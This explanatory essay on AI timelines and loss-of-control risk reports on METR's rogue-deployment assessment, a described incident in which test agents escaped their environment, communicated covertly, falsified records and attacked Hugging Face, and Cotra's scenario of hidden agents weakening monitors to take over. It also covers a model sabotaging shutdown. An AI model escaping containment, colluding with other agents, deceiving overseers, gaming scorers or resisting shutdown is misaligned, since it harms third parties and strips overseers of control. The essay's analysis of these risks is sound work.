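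Kaplan's figure implies that frontier AI could be harder to regulate. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less computing power than people thought, more groups could train one without anybody noticing.

### Two models, five years apart

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has the best-known model of AI automating its own research. One important milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, when the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI.

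Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also give a simple version that anyone can check. Let $u$ be how many times faster AI makes programmers now, $U$ the speedup that would count as an Automated Coder, and $D$ the time in which the extra speed, $u-1$, doubles. The wait is

$$D\times\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates in August were 2, 20 and 5 months, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. The date is sensitive to all three. With a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5, it moves to November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August rather than twice as fast, it moves to about May 2029. The 1.2 figure was the top of the range in one METR study, but METR thought that study's figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

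Using the full model and their own judgement, the three forecasters reached quite different dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons had grown faster than the three expected.

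After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast on 10 November that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

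They worked from an estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures imply about the same number if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, since $2^{0.8}\approx 1.7$. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

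They were sensible to change their minds after such a surprise, but the February date deserves little weight. It comes from a small and unusual set of simulations, in a model that had just made a bad prediction for reasons they couldn't identify. The various methods also confirm one another less than they seem to, because most of them use data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate turns out to be nearer 1.3 than 2, several of the dates will shift later together.

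In early 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler model based on the AI Futures one, with eight parameters instead of 33 and deliberately cautious assumptions. His median estimate in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* was that AI would be doing more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032.

The five-year gap is partly due to timing, since Kwa made his forecast months before METR's assessment. The milestones also differ. But the most interesting disagreement is about research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project, unlike Kwa, treats it as a separate skill that could far exceed human ability. If a company's computers can run 100 experiments a month and five usually succeed, an AI that could choose well enough to make 20 succeed would quadruple the company's progress without more chips. If no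 AI can choose that well, scarce computing power holds research back much more.

Kwa (2026) accepts that research has already sped up, and argued in July that merging eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes the new code is as good as the old, and others at METR disagree. In one standard economic model, if code counts for a third of what a researcher contributes, eight times as much code doubles the researcher's output, because $8^{1/3}=2$. But that assumes a steady supply of useful ideas, and evidence on AI's research taste is still limited. Anthropic's test of next steps gives some support to the AI Futures view, but the 20% result fits Kwa's caution better.

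### Can institutions keep up?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that faster research would change the world at the same speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They argue that people and organisations have to change before a new ability has much effect, and that this will determine how fast the world changes more than the ability itself will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

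Anthropic's experience partly supports them. Its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they have time to pursue, even though few organisations are keener on AI. Hospitals and government departments will presumably adapt more slowly than an AI company. Anthropic also concedes that more intelligence can't remove some delays, such as the decades it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects or the wait for an election that the constitution requires.

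The best reply is that neither danger requires the rest of society to adapt. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, without involving customers, regulators or retraining programmes. If that model acts against the company's wishes, the slow spread of AI through hospitals offers no protection. Biological misuse requires only one capable group to change how it works. Slow institutions may even increase the risk, because vaccine makers, regulators and companies that sell DNA would also be slow to adapt.

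Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest for effects such as economic growth or mass unemployment, which require millions of people to change what they do, and much weaker for rare disasters. They seem to recognise this, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutions to reform, so how long that reform takes matters a great deal.

### What would change in biology

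Faster AI research would probably help models improve sooner at answering biology questions, planning, and designing proteins on a computer, but it would not make cells grow faster. The novices in Active Site's trial struggled mainly with hands-on laboratory work. Astra's greater knowledge of virology brought no clear gain on two tests of predicting experimental results. If models need new laboratory data to improve at such predictions, someone has to run the experiments first.

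Suppose a dangerous biological ability is four years away, with three years of AI progress and one year of laboratory work that nobody can speed up. Doubling the pace of AI research would shorten the wait to two and a half years rather than two, because the laboratory work would still take a year. Better designs might save more time by reducing failed experiments, while a model that needed several rounds of laboratory data would save less. Anthropic expects that robotics might follow quickly after self-improving AI, and this would eventually speed up the physical work too.

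The defences face the same delays. If governments need three years to bring in strict DNA screening and the ability is four years away, they have a year to spare. If the ability arrives in two and a half years, they go six months without that protection. The specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected screening and strong controls on AI models to remove most of the added risk in one scenario, so a gap of even a few months could be dangerous.

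Laboratory trials of uplift would also go out of date sooner than they do now. About eight months passed between the start of Active Site's trial and its results. If AI progressed twice as fast, a trial of that length would span about 16 months' worth of progress at the current pace.

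## How likely is a serious loss of control?

If faster research brings more capable AI agents sooner, people will have less time to prepare for them. But how likely agents are to do serious damage depends on more than when they become capable of it. Bank staff, for example, could steal on any working day, but few try, and auditors catch many of those who do. METR similarly borrows three questions from criminal investigation, asking whether AI agents have the means to do harm, a motive to try, and the opportunity to succeed given the safeguards around them.

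### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to answer these questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

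METR concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. It thought they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months" because the models were improving so quickly.

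METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, and a rogue deployment would depend on all three.

When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial test scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything extreme to gain long-term power. The documented motive is therefore to complete the task by almost any means. That motive is less sinister than a wish for power, but it could still lead an agent to start a rogue deployment if one would help with the task.

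Opportunity depended on the companies' monitoring systems, which caught many instances of bad behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and acted as a hostile model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. The best models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and monitors could read it, so METR judged that these models would find it very hard to evade monitoring as the researcher had.

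The companies had some influence over what METR could publish. They could remove private details, and any of them could have withdrawn without outsiders knowing, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR admits that it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. The companies had no right to approve the final text, and METR stands by its conclusions.

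### The attack on Hugging Face

Less than four months after METR's assessment period ended, agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was running a difficult hacking test on several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents first got out of the test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

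*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee learned in six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

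Those 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had started, but contact with the group had a strong effect. Of the 533 agents that had been in touch with others for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in and a few refused. Those that joined did so even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been looking for the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they had already worked out how to produce the right answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be looking for information about the automatic scorer, because they assumed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

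Bad test design contributed to the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many of the agents involved had an impossible task, and they almost never gave up.

Some of the behaviour is harder to attribute to a flawed test. Agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, sometimes after pressure from others. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 agent records the investigators examined contained falsified entries. The agents always said they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but a human investigator would rely on the same records.

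The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, and that the company found no tampering with its public models or data. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, although OpenAI says this did not affect customer data or its products. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the extent of the damage, so this account comes from the two companies and the outside security firms they hired. The incident was far below the $1.4 billion line on the scale that Stix and colleagues use for loss of control.

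Opportunity probably explains more about the July incident than means or motive does. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but this was an easy test because OpenAI had improved the monitors with knowledge of the incident.

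OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. But the number of attacks also depends on how many agents are running. Suppose one agent in 1,000 tries to break out under test conditions and one in 100,000 does so in ordinary use. A test with 10,000 agents would then produce about ten attempts, and so would a million agents in ordinary use. In July, a single agent set up the main channel that hundreds of others later used, so even a very low rate may be too high if nobody notices the first attempt.

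Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records, and OpenAI could remove private information from their report. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents in the July attack would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Using the attack to estimate the probability of a catastrophe requires an answer to that question.

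### Amodei's warning

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of computers and other devices that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more in later years as AI improved.

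Amodei's forecast covers mid-March to mid-September 2027. He gave no probability, and he wrote about what a swarm could do, not what one would do. If nothing has happened by the end of that September, he could reasonably reply that the ability existed and that nobody saw it used. The forecast depends on three conditions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The first, which has the most support, is that future agents will be about as misaligned as the ones in July. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that three Anthropic models hacked into three other organisations during tests, and that Meta disclosed a similar case in August. METR had already found that agents at several companies routinely exceeded their permissions. However, people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and OpenAI has since changed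 its training to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible.

The kind of misalignment seen in July would not obviously lead to a persistent botnet, though. Those agents were trying to pass a test, and their attack faded on 12 July, when many of their runs ended and they had found little useful information about the scorer. To keep control of the internet, agents would have to keep pursuing a goal after their task ended, or build a botnet as a tool for the task and leave it running. The second seems more likely on current evidence.

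Agents will probably also become more capable, but nobody knows how capable they would have to be to cause a serious loss of control. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will be able to do tasks about three times as long after six months and ten times as long after a year. Progress could be even faster as AI does more of the research on AI. But METR's time-horizon tasks don't include an opponent, and no published test measures how close a swarm is to controlling a large part of the internet.

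The forecast is weakest on the third requirement, inadequate defence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape from test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent another escape. This is evidence that agents could get out, but they would then face every other organisation's defences, as well as the police, internet providers and whoever can switch off the computers they run on.

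Past botnets give some idea of the scale involved. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) that about ten years ago the Mirai malware infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices. There are well over ten billion connected devices in the world. A botnet could do enormous damage with far fewer than that, particularly if it controlled the right ones, but "the entire internet" is several thousand times the size of those four botnets combined, and their operators weren't trying to keep them small.

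Hugging Face's experience supports both sides of the argument about defence. The company detected the intrusion with the help of AI and stopped it within days, before it knew whose agents were responsible. But when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because they couldn't tell a defender's questions from an attacker's. The staff used a downloadable Chinese model instead. A smaller company without the hardware to run such a model might have had no good alternative.

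### Too alarming or too mild?

Three days after Amodei's essay, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that some security experts doubted a botnet could take over the internet at all. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) notes the familiar suspicion that such warnings are partly marketing. Amodei's essay did include one demanding commitment, to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic similar to an employee's.

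The 2026 International AI Safety Report also gave a less alarming assessment. It found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at a level that could lead to a loss of control, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The report predates the July attack, and its definition of loss of control is so strict that the attack would not meet it.

Other critics think Amodei's warning understates the problem, though their complaints differ. Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, mainly objects to the remedy. Amodei proposed outside evaluators at every leading company, then limits on the pace of progress agreed by companies in democracies, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. Olson argues that if he believed his own warning, he would stop Anthropic's most advanced research now, especially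 on AI that builds its successors. She cites the 1974 moratorium in which leading biologists voluntarily stopped certain gene-splicing experiments. She also thinks Amodei tends to exaggerate, so her column is weak support for his dates.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay written after the METR investigation, Ajeya Cotra says that, compared with the cheating agents of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was describing how far behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and gave no probability of a takeover.

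She predicts that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She gives no dates for the rest of her scenario. The hidden agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work. They would eventually control the company's future AI systems, which governments and armies might by then also depend on.

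Cotra's scenario avoids some of the difficulties of Amodei's. Agents that stay inside one company don't have to defeat the whole internet's defenders, and the company keeps supplying them with computing power. But they have to stay hidden for a long time, and METR had found stealth to be one of the agents' weaknesses. Cotra answers that the July agents weren't trying to hide from people and could have made more effort to. That may be true, but nobody has seen agents attempt it at that scale.

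### What the expert panel expects

Most of these warnings come from people who work closely with frontier models. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a wider membership and gives numerical answers to specific questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

In answer to one question, experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about such an event, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had been far less worried than experts about extinction from pathogens.

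The threshold is low in one respect, since a single AI-caused train crash could kill 50 people. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Only some of these events would involve a loss of control, so the 62% figure doesn't measure how likely AI systems are to escape human control.

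If such an event does happen by 2050, both experts and superforecasters saw a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly

$$0.62\times 0.25\approx 0.16,$$

or a 16% chance by 2031. The botnet that Amodei describes would qualify easily, at hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks agents might be capable of it within a year. The experts, on this rough calculation, put only about 16% on every kind of AI disaster of that size or smaller over some five years. They might well give a higher figure now.

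The experts also answered a question about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that would kill more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years. They gave answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
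|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians, and they cover misuse as well as loss of control. The overall risk depends on how likely someone thinks rapid AI progress is. With a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress, the figures for 2100 combine to 4.4%. Someone who considers rapid progress almost certain should put the risk close to 10%, so people disagree about catastrophe partly because they disagree about how good AI will be in 2030.

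Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting first. The evidence since then is mixed. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which shows that governments can move fast. But according to Veiga, after the July attack and the September warnings, President Trump acknowledged that some regulation was needed but played down the need for his administration to hold back AI development.

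### Watching for warning signs

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, uses warning signs instead of probabilities. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide in advance which developments would signal danger, then record which of them have appeared.

They list seven signs. Four concern how a system treats the people in charge of it: scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), deceiving people, manipulating them, and resisting shutdown or correction. The other three are acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradually drifting away from safe behaviour. A scale then shows how serious the signs are overall.

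| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents in real use, or two signs in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work and harm is on a large scale |

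The July attack shows how hard the scale is to apply. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But it also reached a real company, did measurable harm and involved deception and unauthorised resources, which seems closer to Level 4. The scale's wording doesn't make clear whether a case must meet every condition for a level or only some. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing in February, took no position on what the level was then.

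The signs also vary widely in how alarming they are. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, although clearer instructions reduced this sort of behaviour. In another, a program that had learned to collect coins at the right-hand end of a video game kept running to the right after researchers moved the coins. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count both as evidence, and conclude that all seven signs have already appeared. But a sign that appears in a harmless game-playing program as well as in a dangerous agent is little help in telling the two apart. A rise in how often each sign appears per million hours of agents' work would be more informative than a single case.

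Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise further limits. Loss of control might happen in a way nobody has listed. By Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and they may act faster than people can respond. The July attack partly supports the last concern, since OpenAI took about ten weeks after the first unauthorised message to understand what its agents had done. The warning signs were there in May, but the scale would have helped only if someone had been responsible for reading it.

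### Why there is no good base rate

Counting past cases doesn't help much, because a severe loss of control over AI has never happened. There is an old rule for such situations, Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in $n$ trials, the rule gives the chance that it happens on the next one as

$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The estimate then depends on what counts as a trial. If the count starts in about 1956, when AI research began, seventy years without a catastrophe give a chance of 1 in 72, or 1.4%, for the next year. But for nearly all of that time, no program could have escaped human control. If the count starts in 2024, with agents that could do some useful work alone, the rule gives 25% from only two years. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because the first relies on irrelevant years and the second on almost no data.

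Comparable events from other fields are also imperfect guides. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where complex systems behaved in ways that operators couldn't correct in time. These accidents show that people can lose control of thoroughly tested machines. However, an AI system might try to evade its operators' control, and hundreds of copies might act together, which aircraft don't do. Botnets are a closer comparison in some ways, but they are run by criminals, who can be arrested.

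Forecasters could now use several smaller incidents to estimate a base rate for agents breaking out of tests, which seems to be high. To estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, they would also need to know what fraction of such incidents become very serious, and so far none of the handful has.

### Estimates from under 1% to 50%

There is so little evidence that people can put the risk anywhere from under 1% to 50% or more without contradicting the record. Some of that range arises because the estimates cover different events and periods. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at 10%. The panel's median expert also said 10%, but for a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. The table converts these and two other estimates into an annual risk, assuming the risk stays constant.

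| Estimate | Stated chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress: AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Median expert, rapid progress: the same event | 10% | 0.14% |
| Coxon: AI causes human extinction within a decade | 10% | 1% |
| Median expert: AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 4% |

Coxon's annual estimate is about seven times the panel's median expert estimate in the rapid-progress scenario, even though it is for a worse event. The highest estimate in the table is for by far the mildest event. Experts' estimates of AI disaster range from 2% to 62%, but that range is almost meaningless because the estimates are for such different events.

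Real disagreement remains after this tidying up, and it can come from quite small differences of opinion. Cotra's scenario has roughly six steps, from the hidden deployment to the seizure of power. Suppose three people each judge every step equally likely, given that the earlier ones have happened:

$$0.45^6\approx 0.8\%,\qquad 0.7^6\approx 12\%,\qquad 0.9^6\approx 53\%.$$

The first person thinks each step is slightly less likely than not, and the third thinks each is probable. The evidence doesn't rule out either view on steps such as whether a company would notice that its monitoring had stopped working. The first person should also allow for other routes to the same outcome, which a single chain of steps leaves out.

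New evidence will bring people with very different estimates together only slowly. Suppose an incident like July's is three times as likely in a world heading for a serious loss of control as in one that isn't. One such incident should move someone who began at 1% to about 3%, and someone who began at 50% to 75%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to about 72. Four independent incidents of this kind would take the first person from 1% to about 45%.

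Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both support running existing monitors on test agents, which costs little compared with even a 1% chance of disaster. The regular outside assessments METR proposes would not cost much more. The two may disagree about slowing research, which would sacrifice a lot, including the medical advances that Amodei hopes for. If a slowdown removed a fifth of the risk, it would lower the first person's estimate by 0.2 percentage points and the second person's by 10. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make this a national security priority. The first person could accept that and still oppose the halt that Olson wants.

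## How accurate have such forecasts been?

Estimates of the same risk range from under 1% to 50%, so it helps to know who has been right before. The forecasts that can now be checked often underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise, and they overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Forecasts of serious harm are mostly untested.

### Scores on tests

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what a company leader expects in six months will happen in six to 18 months.

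Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

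Todd blames two mistakes for the errors in his early forecasts. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentages as if they rose in a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model's score goes from 10% to 20% in six months. A forecaster who expects another ten points every six months predicts 40% a year later, while one who expects the score to keep doubling every six months predicts 80%.

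Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much more accurate. The first three results in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the last comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Test | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
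| Cybench, hacking | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 81% |

Of the four forecasts, one was almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The largest error was in the forecast for hacking, the most dangerous of the four abilities.

I think these results differ from Todd's partly because of when people scored the forecasts. A forecast for the end of 2026 that was too slow can already be wrong in October because a model has beaten it, while one that was too fast can't be wrong until the year ends. Anyone who scores forecasts early will therefore find more that were too slow, even if forecasters make both mistakes equally often. For example, Todd's prediction of $225 billion in annualised revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but it isn't due yet. Early scoring can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath,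 though.

### The virology date

Most of the specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected AI to reach the abilities on the survey's list between 2030 and 2040. Most predicted that AI would match top virologists after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, so they were off by more than five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats by then, which was another ability on the list.

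The researchers who said 2054 for mathematics were wrong about how fast AI would improve. The biologists answered only months before o3 matched the virologists, so they were probably also wrong about how good models already were. Survey organisers can easily fix this second problem by running the test on current models and showing participants the scores before asking for a date. But the specialists could not have learned from this what a high score meant for laboratory work, which is much harder to forecast.

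### Cotra's early correction

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured would be 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December.

METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She warned that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very noisy and that METR might struggle to write tasks long enough to check her new guess.

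Cotra's correction was reasonable, but it may prove less accurate than her original forecast. METR's November figure for the best public model was 27 hours. If that grows at the rate METR currently estimates, it will be about 35 hours at the end of the year, which is within her original range and far below 100.

However, METR got the 27 hours from a new and harder set of tasks. If the February estimate of 12 hours had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached roughly 75 hours by late November. So the February estimate may have been too high, the new tasks may give shorter horizons for the same ability, or both. Whoever scores the forecast the following January will have to decide which tasks count, and that decision could determine whether Cotra's original forecast was too low or the correction was too high.

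Cotra also made ten predictions about particular achievements, five that she thought 80% likely by the end of the year and five that she thought 20% likely. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true:

$$5\times 0.8+5\times 0.2=5.$$

Cotra scored the ten milestones in August, with a lot of help from AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly reached two of them by finishing a Pokémon game at about a ten-year-old's level and solving the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple but saleable game from a short prompt. It had arguably done research good enough for a top mathematics journal, though perhaps without being able to write the paper well. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But with three or four of the ten done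 and more than four months left, the final count could still be close to five.

Cotra found no sign that an AI agent had met her milestone of organising a wedding for 100 guests, and couldn't establish whether one had organised a child's birthday party. She attributes the failure to organise a wedding to poor reliability and judgement. A months-long plan in the physical world depends on those qualities much more than an Olympiad problem does. Cotra adds that she chose milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI, so her list probably overstates what AI can do.

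### How AI 2027 has done

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with enough numerical predictions to grade. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the predicted measures during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, based on preliminary data, and in October Todd gave a range of 70% to 90%.

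To turn a pace into a new date, divide the time from the start of the scenario by the pace. *AI 2027* has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace,

$$\frac{21}{0.65}\approx 32 \text{ months},\qquad \frac{33}{0.65}\approx 51 \text{ months},$$

so the same events would run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Either would be a modest delay for a forecast that many people thought absurdly fast. But the calculation assumes that the rest of the scenario will fall behind by the same proportion, and the scenario's most important steps haven't happened yet.

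The 65% is also an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Progress on time horizons was either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, depending on whether you grade the graph the AI Futures Project originally published, which contained an error, or the model behind it. A simple average over all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category.

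Lifland and Kokotajlo published an unflattering grade of their own work, which is rare and makes me trust the exercise more. Their grade for biology is less convincing. In their scenario, a model in late 2025 could give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons. They called this "on track" because OpenAI had raised its biological rating to High and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that these were precautionary decisions, and that there was much less evidence of AI helping novices with laboratory work or helping experts past their real bottlenecks. The reader was right. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out that its model had this ability, and that isn't enough to mark the prediction as correct.

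A grade can also go out of date quickly. In February, Lifland and colleagues' estimate of AI's help with research was one of the measures furthest behind *AI 2027*'s predictions. In November, they calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Their own expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026. It's good that they respond to evidence, but a reader who planned around their latest date would have had to change plans more than once.

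### Who predicted the laboratory trial?

Forecasts about Active Site's trial were wrong in the opposite direction. Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the medians.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
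| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
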